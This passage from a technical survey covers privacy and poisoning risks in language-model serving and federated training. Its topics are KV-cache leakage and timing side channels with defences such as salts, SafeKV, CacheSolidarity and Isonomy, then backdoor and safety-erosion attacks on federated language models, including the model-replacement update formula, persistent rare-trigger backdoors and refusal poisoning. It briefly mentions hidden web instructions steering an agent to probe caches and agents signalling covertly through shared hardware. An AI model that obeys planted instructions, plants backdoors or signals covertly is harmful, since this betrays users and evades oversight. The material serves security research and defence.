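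The guard was less successful against hidden instructions. Meta-SecAlign obeyed 10.0% of them, down from 29.6%, but partly because it refused to answer at all. A stricter version of the guard reduced the rate to zero but refused 18% of harmless inputs. An attacker who knew the stricter guard's weights could retrain the smaller model to get around it, raising compliance with harmful requests to 73–88%.

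### How much of the input a cache gives away

A cache can also leak information that an agent never meant to share. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. Anyone with the receiving model's weights can therefore compute them for every token in the vocabulary and find the closest match to each cache entry. Baser and colleagues used this method to recover 94.6% of tokens from caches translated by a standard Qwen mapper. They recovered every name, diagnosis and identity number from 500 invented medical and financial records.

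Asif and colleagues designed LCGuard to prevent such reconstruction by transforming the cache before an agent sends it. One network is trained to reconstruct the agent's private input from the transformed cache, while the transformation is trained to make this difficult and keep the cache useful for the other agents' task. With four Qwen3-4B agents, LCGuard cut the rate of successful reconstruction from 87.1% to 21.6%. A helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and the system remained 3.6 times as fast as exchanging text. Adding random noise instead left 33.2% of reconstructions successful and reduced helpfulness to 0.285. Training agents not to reveal secrets in their written answers hardly helped (84.5%), because the secrets were still in the caches.

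LCGuard reduces leakage but doesn't guarantee privacy. In another test, the attack's success rate rose from 28.5% with a weak reconstruction network to 36.5% with a strong one, and an attacker could build an even stronger one. The researchers applied the transformation to the last layer's keys and values and did not test the lookup attack, which might still work if a system also sends the first layer unchanged. Some of the results also need checking because, for two other models, the attack rates and helpfulness scores on two different benchmarks are identical for all five methods, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

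### Use outside research

Companies routinely move caches between servers, as Cloudflare does between its prefill and decode servers. This is not communication between agents, because each cache belongs to a single request and the same model writes and reads it. Coding assistants that delegate work to other agents still use text.

Companies have only begun to offer translation between different models. Baser and colleagues cite a hosted service that OneTriangle described in November 2026, and note that commercial services already train mappers on customers' data. Their experiments used openly available models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and Brito and Baquero tested no deployed system. None of these studies documents an attack on a commercial product whose agents exchange caches.

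## What would isolate instances that share a server?

Under Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference, a tenant is isolated if nothing it observes depends on what other tenants send. On a language model service, a tenant observes the words of each reply, when each token arrives, the reported number of cached tokens, the bill and any error message. Isolation therefore requires cache entries other tenants can't reach, memory that holds none of their data, and arithmetic whose results don't depend on the rest of the batch. It also requires response times that don't vary with the server's work for others, which is the hardest to achieve.

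### A different cache key for each tenant

A prefix cache chains the hashes of its blocks, so changing the first hash changes all the rest. Addagada uses this in a design called KVGov, which computes a cache salt for each customer:

salt = HMAC(server's secret, customer's identity)

h₀ = H(salt, tokens of block 0)

HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret. With different salts, Bob's requests never match Alice's cache entry, even if he guesses her whole prompt. This closes the leak through cache timing and cached-token counts. If the salt goes into the keys of passages as well as openings, it also stops one tenant from poisoning a passage that another will reuse.

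Computing the salt adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. vLLM introduced its salt option after a public vulnerability report in 2025 (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026, *CacheSolidarity*). Operators still have to switch it on, and some shared cache stores drop the salt. Salts also don't work for semantic caches, because these store finished replies and return them for questions with a similar meaning, without requiring an exact match. For those caches, operators have to keep a separate index for each customer.

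The main drawback of a salt is lost reuse, which depends on how much different people's prompts overlap. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), Chu, Shen and colleagues found that 9% to 63% of cached content was reusable between users, depending on the dataset. Giving each user a separate cache increased the time to the first token by 2% to 9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

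Operators also have to decide who counts as a tenant. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. Sun and Xiao recommend one salt per trust domain, a group whose members may learn about one another's requests. A relay or app that sends everyone's requests through one account would have to pass on a separate key for each group. Smaller groups mean less cache reuse.

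### Clean memory and consistent arithmetic

A salt doesn't help if the server reads the wrong memory, as in the Cloudflare incident. The server could erase each page of memory when a request ends, and a rough calculation suggests this would take little time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the keys and values of 10,000 tokens take up about 1.3 gigabytes. An L40S, a common data-centre graphics processor, can overwrite that much memory in roughly 1.5 milliseconds, while computing the keys and values takes it about three quarters of a second.

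If the pages had been erased, the Cloudflare bug would still have produced bad replies, but they wouldn't have contained strangers' text. Erasing a page doesn't prevent late data from another machine from being written to it, so the server must also keep the page reserved until every transfer into it has ended. The server also needs to check that a page belongs to the request about to read it, in case an error or an attacker has changed the page number.

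An operator can stop requests in a batch from affecting one another's numbers by using batch-invariant kernels, which slow generation somewhat, and a separate rounding step for each token.

### Sharing only harmless text

Much of what people send to a model isn't private. Thousands of users of an app may send the same instructions, and many may ask about the same public document. Several designs therefore let tenants share some of the cache, which requires a way to identify text that is safe to share.

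SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues built, keeps every new cache entry private until a classifier clears its text for sharing with other users. The classifier first checks for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, then runs the text through a 1-billion-parameter language model. If the result is uncertain, the large model that the server runs for its customers rechecks the text together with the recent conversation. This happens for fewer than 8% of requests. The checks run in the background, so they don't delay replies.

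SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches for each user. In multi-turn chats with DeepSeek-R1, the wait for the first token was 118% longer with separate caches than with full sharing, but only 34% longer with SafeKV. In more than 94% of the time windows tested, on average, attackers couldn't reliably tell cache hits from misses for sensitive text.

SafeKV's protection depends on how well its classifier recognises sensitive text. The small model was about 97% accurate on messages with explicit personal data, but only about 50% accurate on longer prompts where the context made the text sensitive. Large models such as DeepSeek-R1 were over 90% accurate on those prompts, but SafeKV uses the large model only when the small one has low confidence. If the small model labels sensitive text as safe with high confidence, other users get access to it. Pennas and colleagues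 built their own version of SafeKV, since its code isn't public, and found that it missed about 3% of prompts with secrets. One missed prompt included "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals a medical condition without naming it.

SafeKV also monitors reuse by dividing the number of different users by the number of hits, and makes an entry private again if the pattern looks like an attack. Chu and colleagues describe a high ratio as suspicious in one place and a low one in another, so it isn't clear what triggers the safeguard. It also reacts only after somebody has begun to test the cache, and a single request can be enough to reveal whether a text is cached.

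*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes individual words from sharing instead of whole blocks. In a collection of web questions with supporting passages, 8.8% of the average prompt came from the user, and a detector of personal data marked 0.2% of the prompt as sensitive. CachePrune removes the marked words and shares suitable stretches of the rest, wherever they appear in a prompt. On three datasets, the first token arrived after 273 to 705 milliseconds, compared with 797 to 1,675 without sharing. The test favoured reuse because, before each request, the researchers sent a near-copy that differed only in the sensitive words. Answer quality fell slightly on two of the datasets.

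In the attack tests, nobody recovered a marked word directly from the cache, because CachePrune never shares marked words. An attacker who had recovered the surrounding text could guess 2.2% of the marked words exactly. But the same detector that marked the words also decided which words counted as sensitive in the test. In a simulation where the detector missed some sensitive words, attackers could recover those. A personal-data detector would probably also miss "the merger is off", since the sentence contains no name or number.

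CachePrune reuses stretches of text even when the text before them differs. HijackKV exploited this kind of reuse, so an operator using CachePrune would have to check for altered answers as well as leaks. SafeKV avoids this problem because it shares only exact prefixes.

An operator can also set a rule that doesn't require a model to understand the text. Addagada proposes leaving an app's standard instructions unsalted and adding the customer's salt at the first block after them. All customers could then share the instructions, but everything after them would stay separate. For a 2,000-token template followed by 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates a wait of 41 milliseconds, compared with 33 if everything is cached and 150 if nothing is. This keeps 93% of the time saved by full sharing, but the figure drops to 63% with a 1,500-token template.

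These are extrapolations, because vLLM can add a salt only at the start of a prompt. Addagada also tested KVGov's protection only in a simulation. A complete salt reduced the success rate of three known attacks from 100% to zero, which must happen if the hash function is sound. When the cache was instead cleared at the end of each session, two of the attacks still succeeded 19.5% and 9.8% of the time. A rule based on templates works only if the operator knows where the private text begins. If a scan for personal data finds that point instead, KVGov depends on a classifier too.

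### Blocking suspicious reuse

Pennas and colleagues' CacheSolidarity records who created each cache entry and detects when another user reuses it, without examining the text. Suppose Alice sends a standard template followed by her medical history, and Bob sends the same template followed by his own. CacheSolidarity lets Bob reuse the template and flags the last block that the two prompts share. If Carol then sends the template with a guess at Alice's history, she can reuse the cache only as far as the flagged block, and the server computes the rest from scratch. Alice can still reuse the cache for her whole prompt.

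This defense allowed up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% shorter waits than separate caches for each user, and added only 0.007 milliseconds of work per request. Pennas and colleagues estimate that it protects 96% of prompts that contain secrets. It can't protect a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier block to flag. It also can't stop an attacker who guesses correctly before anyone else has reused the template. In simulated attacks, a language model's first guess was right for 1.5% to 5% of the prompts.

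That percentage is low because the attacker had to guess an unknown secret. Someone checking whether a text they already have is in the cache doesn't need to guess. Sun and Xiao ran CacheSolidarity with its protection permanently on and could almost always tell from a single test whether another user had sent a given text. The flags also leaked information, because their position depends on what other users have sent and determines how much of a later prompt the server can reuse.

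### Why saved time is hard to hide

A provider could let everyone share the cache and delay the replies that benefit from it. The provider would still save computation, and an attacker's reply would arrive no sooner than without the cache. But the requests queued behind a cache hit still finish early, and some of them may belong to the attacker. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao work out how much this reveals.

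Suppose Mallory sends a test request that takes 100 milliseconds if its text isn't cached and 30 if it is. Five more of her requests wait behind it and take 100 milliseconds each. Without a cache hit, they finish after 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 milliseconds. With a hit, they finish after 130, 230, 330, 430 and 530. The provider can hold back the reply to the test request until 100 milliseconds have passed, but the other five still finish 70 milliseconds early, which gives Mallory five chances to notice the difference.

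Processing requests in steps can make the difference larger. In the vLLM setup that Sun and Xiao used, a step processes at most 2,048 tokens. If the waiting requests fill their steps exactly, even 16 extra tokens push the end of a request into the next step, delaying that request by about 156 milliseconds.

Sun and Xiao measure the attacker's advantage, which is how much more often the attacker answers "cached" when the text is cached than when it isn't. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the attacker is always right. On a single server handling a replay of real commercial traffic, at up to half its capacity, one test gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The test request's own response time gave at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text. On a busy server, a hit may therefore be hard to detect from the response time of the request that caused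 it, but still be detectable from the requests behind it. This is a problem for CacheSolidarity, which has an option to suspend its protection when hits and misses take about the same time.

The attack has limits. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the server had sometimes discarded the victim's text. With four servers that received requests in turn, a single test for a 1,024-token text gave an advantage of only 0.02 to 0.11, because the test seldom reached the server that held the text. The attack can only show whether a known text is in the cache, and the researchers didn't try it on a commercial service.

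Random delays would have to be very long to help. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds almost defeated one attack in Addagada's simulation, but Sun and Xiao's attack kept an advantage of about 0.99 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more. To reduce the advantage to 0.1, the server would have to delay every reply by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on how the attacker arranged the requests.

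Sun and Xiao also give a proof that doesn't depend on any particular attack. A tenant learns about the service only through replies, their timing, usage counts and bills. Any benefit from someone else's cached text has to show up there, for example as a shorter wait. If everything a tenant observes is equally likely with and without the other person's text, then the average wait is the same too, and the tenant has gained nothing. More generally,

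benefit ≤ R × k × ε

where R is the range of whatever the tenant cares about, k is the number of other accounts that sent the text, and ε is the largest advantage the provider allows an attacker. If waits range from 0 to 1 second, five other accounts sent the text and ε is 0.01, sharing can shorten a tenant's average wait by at most 1 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 seconds.

With ε at zero, only the provider can benefit. It could simulate a server without sharing, release each reply when that server would have released it, and leave the processor idle for the time saved. This would reduce energy use but wouldn't let the provider serve more customers. The provider would also need batch-invariant kernels and precise timing. Because it can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, it would have to add a small pause to every step that might contain a hit. On a fully loaded server, those pauses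 would use up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

### Delaying only the request that hits

The same two researchers, Sun and Xiao (2026), are more hopeful about large services in *Isonomy*. They argue that a customer of a service with very many servers may be unable to notice the work done for anyone else. If so, delaying only the request that hits the cache could be enough after all.

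They tested this on the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One request contained either a very long new prompt or a short one, and the researchers tried to tell which from the response times of other requests sent just before and after it. They could tell the two apart from the request's own response time, with advantages of 0.79 to nearly 1, but found no detectable effect on the other requests. For those sent just after it, the test ruled out an advantage above 0.037. Assuming a cache hit disturbs other requests no more than a long prompt does, the advantage from a hit is at most 0.074.

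Isonomy, a system built for such services, shares one cache among all requests but by default isolates each request from every other, even within the same account. Sun and Xiao want this protection because an AI agent often sends requests that nobody reviews. Hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent test the cache for its own company's other prompts.

When a request hits text cached by someone else, Isonomy estimates when the reply would have been ready without the hit. The estimate has to be for the server that would otherwise have handled the request, because a hit often sends the request to a different machine with a different queue. Isonomy then holds the reply until about that time, with a random element to cover errors in the estimate. When the estimate was for the wrong server, tests could detect hits again.

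On two servers, Isonomy kept 97.7% to 98.4% of the throughput of unprotected sharing. Separate caches for each account kept 94.5% when people mostly reused their own text and 80.2% when they mostly reused other people's. In tests on up to eight servers, the estimated advantage was at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. But there were too few tests on the longest texts to rule out an advantage of about 0.2 for them.

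Customers don't get faster replies from their own cache hits, but the hits let the same servers handle more requests. In one test, Isonomy delayed replies that used the cache by an average of 340 milliseconds, and other replies by 19.

An alternative mode does not rely on the estimate to set the release time. It reserves the computing time that the cache hit would have saved and gives it to another waiting request of a suitable size, or to meaningless filler if there is none. Throughput was only 1.07 to 1.26 times that of a server with no reuse, lower than with a separate cache for each account. In one workload, 39% of the tokens the servers processed were filler.

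Isonomy is consistent with the proof in *Where the Savings Go*. The extra capacity reaches customers as shorter queues, so it is a signal in principle. But the bound multiplies the leakage by the number of accounts. When thousands of accounts share a cache, effects too small to detect individually can add up to a substantial benefit.

The protection depends on the size of the service. Requests on a small cluster can reveal one another's work, as the attack on queued requests showed, so Isonomy could leak information there even if it timed every reply perfectly. The commercial tests used one model from each company and covered only some ways of sending requests. An operator that wants to use Isonomy would have to repeat the test on its own service, and probably again whenever it changes how it distributes requests.

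| Design | What decides which text tenants share | Speed | Reported protection | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt for each account | The account | 80–95% of the throughput of full sharing | No cache hits between accounts | Prompts of other users of the same account |
| SafeKV | A classifier | 1.36–2.66 times the throughput of separate user caches | Over 94% of attack windows | Sensitive text that the classifier misses |
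| CachePrune | A classifier | First token 2.4–4.5 times as fast as without sharing | No direct recovery of marked words | Unmarked words, and guesses from context |
| KVGov with a shared template | A rule or a scan for personal data | Estimated 63–93% of the time saved by full sharing | Simulated only | Which templates are in use |
| CacheSolidarity | Earlier reuse by other users | Waits up to 30% shorter than with separate user caches | 96% of prompts with secrets | A correct first guess |
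| Isonomy | Nothing; it hides hits instead | About 98% of the throughput of full sharing | Advantage of at most 0.07 | Effects on other requests, if they are noticeable |

The percentages can't be used to rank the designs, because each study used its own prompts, attacks and baselines. For most operators, a salt is the safest choice. It needs no classifier or assumptions about the size of the service, and in the Isonomy tests it reduced throughput by 5% to 20%.

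### Separate machines and confidential computing

Some influences remain even if the software works correctly. Sun and Xiao found that a graphics processor runs faster for a short time after it has been idle, so the time saved by a cache hit can affect later requests. A Rowhammer attack can change another tenant's data on the same machine. In tests reported in autumn 2026, AI agents could signal to each other through shared hardware or a shared inference server.

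A tenant with its own machines shares no cache, memory, batch or queue with other tenants. Its cache store must also be separate, since a shared one would connect the tenants again. But the tenant needs its own copy of the model and has to pay for idle hours. It also loses most of the efficiency of batching if it sends only a few requests at a time. A large company that keeps its servers busy may lose little, but a small customer's cost per reply could be many times higher.

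Confidential computing protects customers from the company that operates the machine, but not from a flaw in the program that handles their data. It runs the program in an enclave, a protected environment whose memory the processor encrypts so that neither the operator nor the machine's other software can read it. The processor can also sign a statement of which program is running, which customers can check before they send any data.

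NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes such a case. The company offers a confidential mode for customers who don't want to trust it with their prompts. An intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's servers. On 8 November 2026, the intruder could have observed requests while the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. Encryption couldn't prevent this, because SGLang has to read a prompt to process it, and the intruder's code ran inside the same environment. Customers couldn't have learned of the flaw from a signed statement either, since it identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program has flaws.

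The intruder also downloaded account details of about 100 users, and chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents that ran outside the confidential environment. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had accessed the stored conversations or uploaded files of its Private Chat service. It fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to the SGLang developers.

An enclave doesn't separate tenants who use the same copy of SGLang inside it. Each tenant would need an enclave with its own serving program and copy of the model, which would cost nearly as much as separate machines.

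## How does one participant's update reach every copy of a model?

Separate caches, clean memory and separate machines isolate instances only while their weights stay fixed. Federated learning removes that isolation by design, because participants train a shared model together. The risk depends on how much influence one participant can gain and whether anyone would notice.

### Federated averaging

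McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging for data that people may not want to upload, such as what they type on their phones. Training runs in rounds. The server picks some participants at random and sends them the current weights. Each participant trains the model on its own data, usually for many steps, and sends back the result. The server then averages the results, counting participants with more data more heavily:

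new weights = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here w₁ is the first participant's weights after training, and n₁ is the number of examples it used. A hospital with 600 patient records counts six times as much as one with 100. The server sends out the new weights and the next round begins, while the records stay at each hospital throughout.

In the first section's example, one participant's training raised a model's only weight from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose there are ten participants with equal amounts of data, and the other nine leave the weight at 0.5. The average is (0.9 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.54, so the participant's change shrinks to a tenth of its size but reaches all ten copies. Anyone who enters 10 now gets 5.4 instead of 5.

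Averaging works only if every participant starts from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each network on 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random weights, but was clearly better than either network when they had started from the same weights.

### Model replacement

An attacker's update normally shrinks in the average like everyone else's. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that the attacker can compensate by multiplying the update before sending it. Let G be the current weights and u₁ to uₘ the updates from m equal participants. The server computes

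new G = G + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ) / m

An attacker who wants the new weights to be G + d can solve this for their own update:

attacker's update = m × d − (sum of the other updates)

The attacker can't see the other updates, but when the model is almost fully trained, they point in different directions and largely cancel out. The attacker can therefore treat their sum as zero and send m × d.

The server averages the updates, so with ten equal participants, an attacker who wants to change the model by a length of 3 must send an update of length 30. (The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to all the weights.) If the other nine updates mostly cancel and sum to an update of length 2, the final change misses the attacker's target by only 0.2. An update of length 3 from the attacker would have moved the model by just 0.3.

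The factor isn't always the number of participants, because some servers apply only part of the average in each round. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it from round to round and test the model that comes back. Smaller factors often work too.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier and on a next-word prediction model trained on posts from about 80,000 Reddit users. Both models were tiny by today's standards and had no attention layers. One backdoor made the classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and another made the word model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". To create a backdoored model, the attacker mixed backdoor examples with ordinary ones and trained in small steps, so that the result stayed close to the current shared model.

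A single attacker installed the backdoor in a single round. It worked almost 100% of the time immediately afterwards, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. Poisoned training data without the multiplication had no such effect.

With 100 of 80,000 participants taking part in each round, however, the server would pick any given attacker only once in 800 rounds on average. An attacker who controlled eight participants would get a turn about every 100 rounds, and this was enough to keep the word backdoor working about half the time. Data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many participants for the same result. (The paper gives two different figures for this, one of them much higher.)

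An attacker could also use this leverage to ruin the model, for instance by sending random numbers, but the operator would notice this much sooner than a backdoor. An intermediate attack changes how the model treats a whole subject, such as requests for help with crimes. This change needs no trigger, but tests of general ability don't reveal it. Much of the recent work on language models is about such changes.

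### Why some backdoors last

Once the attacker stops, the other participants' updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. How quickly this happens depends on whether their data affect the weights that hold it. In the model with one weight, the gradient is proportional to the input, so an input of 0 leaves the weight unchanged. Something similar happens to the weights for rare words in a language model. The Reddit model stored a separate vector for each of 50,000 words, and these vectors made up 94% of its weights. Participants who never write "Astoria" don't change that word's vector, so whatever the attacker stored there remains.

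Backdoors with common trigger phrases faded sooner, although the one triggered by "like driving" still lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted early in training also disappeared quickly, because participants' updates are large and mostly agree at that stage.

Later attacks exploited this deliberately. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) used triggers that look like ordinary inputs but hardly ever occur in training or test data. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) changed only weights that normal training changes little, and could make backdoors last twice as long in tests on ten tasks. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) hid backdoors in the vectors of rare words and needed fewer than 1% of participants to be malicious.

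*SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2024) points out that a rare trigger seldom appears in real use, which is a drawback for the attacker. The paper measured how long a backdoor lasted in GPT-2, an early transformer with 124 million weights. Ten of 8,000 participants took part in each round, and for 30 rounds one of the ten was malicious. The backdoor worked more than half the time for 355 rounds with a plain attack, 391 with Neurotoxin and 565 with the paper's own method. Neurotoxin had helped far more on an older kind of model without attention layers.

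Those lifetimes assume an attacker with unusual access. If the server picks ten participants at random each round, an attacker needs to control about 800 of the 8,000 participants to have one in every round.

### Attacks on language models

Few participants could retrain and upload a whole large language model, so they usually freeze it and train an adapter. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adapter for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. The server averages the adapters and sends the result to every participant.

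*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) showed that participants can weaken a shared model's safety training just by training on harmful examples, which a program can generate. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, measured how the damage grows with the number of attackers. Ten participants with 500 examples each trained Llama 3.1 8B for 100 rounds, with three taking part in each round. The researchers gave the model harmful requests and rated its replies in two ways, by searching for telltale phrases and by using a language model as a judge.

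| Malicious participants out of ten | Replies rated safe by phrase search | Replies rated safe by a language model | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 75.8% | 2.72 |
| 2 | 60.8% | 20.8% | 3.18 |
| 3 | 51.7% | 14.8% | 3.18 |
| 4 | 43.3% | 7.3% | 3.28 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 7.7% | 3.34 |

Two attackers caused most of the damage, although with random selection about 47% of the rounds would include neither of them. The helpfulness score rose, so a test of general quality would not have revealed the damage. With a different set of ordinary conversations, two attackers reduced the share of responses that the language model rated safe from 53.9% to 10.6%, and helpfulness fell slightly.

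The model wasn't especially safe without attackers either, probably because the honest participants trained on ordinary conversations. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) reports that when ten honest participants trained Llama 2 7B, its safety score was 38.5 with no safety examples and 95 when 3% of each participant's examples taught it to refuse harmful requests.

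Their attack extends this habit of refusing to harmless subjects. The attacker trains the model to refuse ordinary questions about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or the Democratic Party. The attacker also adds the same questions about other groups, with normal answers. With one malicious participant in ten and 30 rounds of training, the model refused an average of 58.75% of questions about the targeted groups. This rose to 66.25% when the attacker also changed the training formula to give those examples more weight.

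When two in ten participants were malicious, the model refused 95% of questions about the Democratic Party and 13% of questions on other subjects. With the changed formula, those figures were 98% and 2%. The model's helpfulness score barely changed, and its safety score stayed at 90 or above. This attack needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the party.

Refusals are comparatively easy to teach because the model already knows how to refuse. Al Mamun and colleagues express this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far new probabilities are from old ones. If a model refuses a question with probability p, the smallest change that raises this probability to a is

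a × ln(a / p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) / (1 − p))

Raising a model's refusal rate from 10% to 90% takes a change of about 1.76 nats, measured by KL divergence. Raising another kind of reply from 0.1% to 90% takes at least 5.89 nats. The attack can therefore work with small updates. In one test, the poisoned updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest ones were.

### Poisoned data in honest hands

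The attacker doesn't have to join the training. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies participants who follow the rules but have unknowingly collected poisoned examples, perhaps from a public dataset. Ten participants trained adapters for two 7-billion-parameter models over 100 rounds. The triggers were either the word "Firstly" or meaningless strings such as "tq".

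When 10% of each of the ten participants' examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked 93% to almost 100% of the time, depending on the model, dataset and trigger. With 2%, it still worked more than 70% of the time. The number of participants with poisoned data also mattered a great deal. When only one participant had poisoned data, at the 10% level, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. With four such participants, it worked more than 60% of the time. In that test, 4% of all the examples were poisoned, twice the share in the test where each participant had 2%.

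Spreading poisoned data across participants helps an attacker because averaging preserves changes that the updates share. If all ten updates contain a change of 0.3 in the same direction, the average does too, but if only one contains it, the average change is 0.03. One heavily poisoned participant can't easily make up the difference, because once its copy has learned the backdoor, its loss on the poisoned examples is close to zero and further training on them barely changes the model.

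### Adapters whose parts look normal

A LoRA adapter, a common type, consists of two small matrices, A and B, whose product AB is the change to the model's weights. Some systems check and average A and B separately, then multiply the averages. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this with an A and a B that each look normal but have a harmful product.

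Suppose A and B are single numbers. Some honest participants send A = 1 and B = −1, and others send A = −1 and B = 1, so the product is −1 in both cases. An attacker sends A = 1 and B = 1. Some honest participants also send A = 1, and others also send B = 1, but the attacker's product is +1.

In the experiments, two of ten participants were malicious and all ten took part in every round. The share of openly malicious replies rose from 1.4% to 6.6% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, from 0.4% to 3.7% on the 13-billion version, and from 3.1% to 5.1% on the 33-billion version. These increases are much smaller than those in the attacks on safety and refusals. The 833% increase that Dong and colleagues highlight is a rise from 0.81% to 7.56% on one group of topics.

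The evidence that the attack makes replies worse in general is also unclear. The paper's text reports that a score for matching reference answers fell from 0.83 to 0.71 on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the results table shows it rising from 0.77 to 0.83.

The server has more influence than any participant because it controls what everyone receives. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that averages the updates and then trains a backdoor into the result before sending it out, which no check on the participants' updates can prevent.

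### Attention layers and other layers as carriers

Training can change any weights, so a backdoor doesn't have to be in the attention layers. Choe and colleagues tested this in federated training by letting the attacker change only one kind of weight matrix in GPT-2 at a time. Attention matrices could carry the backdoor, but it worked best in the first matrix of the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. They suggest that this matrix responds to particular patterns in the text, which makes it a natural place to store a trigger.

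Liu and colleagues found something similar outside federated learning. They trained two backdoors into adapters for Llama 2 7B. One made the model mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI, and the other made its answers about Joe Biden negative. They then removed one part of the adapter at a time, including the parts for the attention layer's query, key and value matrices and for the matrix that processes the layer's output.

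| Part of the adapter removed | Answers that mention Amazon | Positivity of answers about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 31.8 |
| Queries | 95% | 32.6 |
| Keys | 90% | 29.7 |
| Values | 75% | 63.3 |
| Attention output | 82.5% | 58.7 |
| Feed-forward | 35% | 68.7 |
| (Adapter without a backdoor) | 0% | 76.2 |

Removing the feed-forward part weakened both backdoors most. Removing the values and the attention output also weakened them, especially the Biden backdoor, while removing the queries and keys had little effect. The backdoors therefore seem to have changed what the model computed from the trigger more than which tokens it attended to.

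This evidence is thin, because Liu and colleagues never removed all the attention parts together, and the feed-forward part is larger than any one of them. The Amazon percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests only about 40 test questions. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) also targets particular layers, but in image networks without attention. Still, both studies of language models suggest that protecting only the attention layers would leave much of the model open to attack.

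### Real systems

Choe and colleagues name Google's Gboard keyboard, healthcare and self-driving vehicles as real applications of federated learning, but the attacks on language models use research software. Dong and colleagues attacked a framework called FedIT, and Tao and colleagues built their test on one called OpenFedLLM.

The attacks described here are simulations, and none of the studies reports one against a deployed system. Such attacks could still have happened unnoticed, because a successful backdoor leaves the model's ordinary accuracy intact. Even an operator who found a backdoor might be unable to tell who had sent it if the system used secure aggregation, a form of encryption that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

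How well the simulations match reality depends on who takes part. A keyboard app may have millions of participants, and an attacker can join with a few modified phones. Each phone has very little effect on the shared model unless the attacker multiplies its update, and a server can limit the size of updates. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade.

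The experiments with ten participants are closer to a setup where a group of hospitals or banks trains a model together. Any two malicious members would be institutions that the others know by name and probably have contracts with. Honest members picking up poisoned data elsewhere may be a more likely danger than a member attacking deliberately.

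## Can a poisoned update be detected or its effect limited?

Model replacement works because plain averaging doesn't limit how much one participant can change the result. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the same is true of any fixed weighted sum of the updates. To limit an attacker's influence, the server has to change the updates before averaging them or combine them using a rule other than a fixed weighted sum.

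### Capping the length of an update

The simplest defence is clipping. The server sets a maximum length M, and shrinks any longer update to that length without changing its direction:

clipped update = update / max(1, length / M)

If the server caps the length of each update at 1, it divides an update of length 30 by 30 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. With ten equally weighted participants, one attacker can then move the average by at most 0.1 per round. A change of length 3, which model replacement achieves in one round without the cap, takes at least 30 rounds with it. The attacker has to take part in all of those rounds, while the honest participants' training may be undoing the change.

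*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on a model that learned to read digits from 3,383 people's handwriting, with 30 people taking part in each round. An attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. Capping the length of updates at 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, even though the attacker knew the cap. A cap of 5 didn't stop it, but adding a little random noise to the clipped updates weakened it.

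The cap therefore has to be close to the length of a normal update, and some backdoor updates are short enough to stay under it. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* changes only the vectors of a few rare words, so its updates can be short. Clipping slowed this attack slightly during training, but the final backdoor worked almost as well as it did without clipping. A stricter cap weakened the backdoor but also made the model worse at its ordinary task.

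### Rules that ignore outliers

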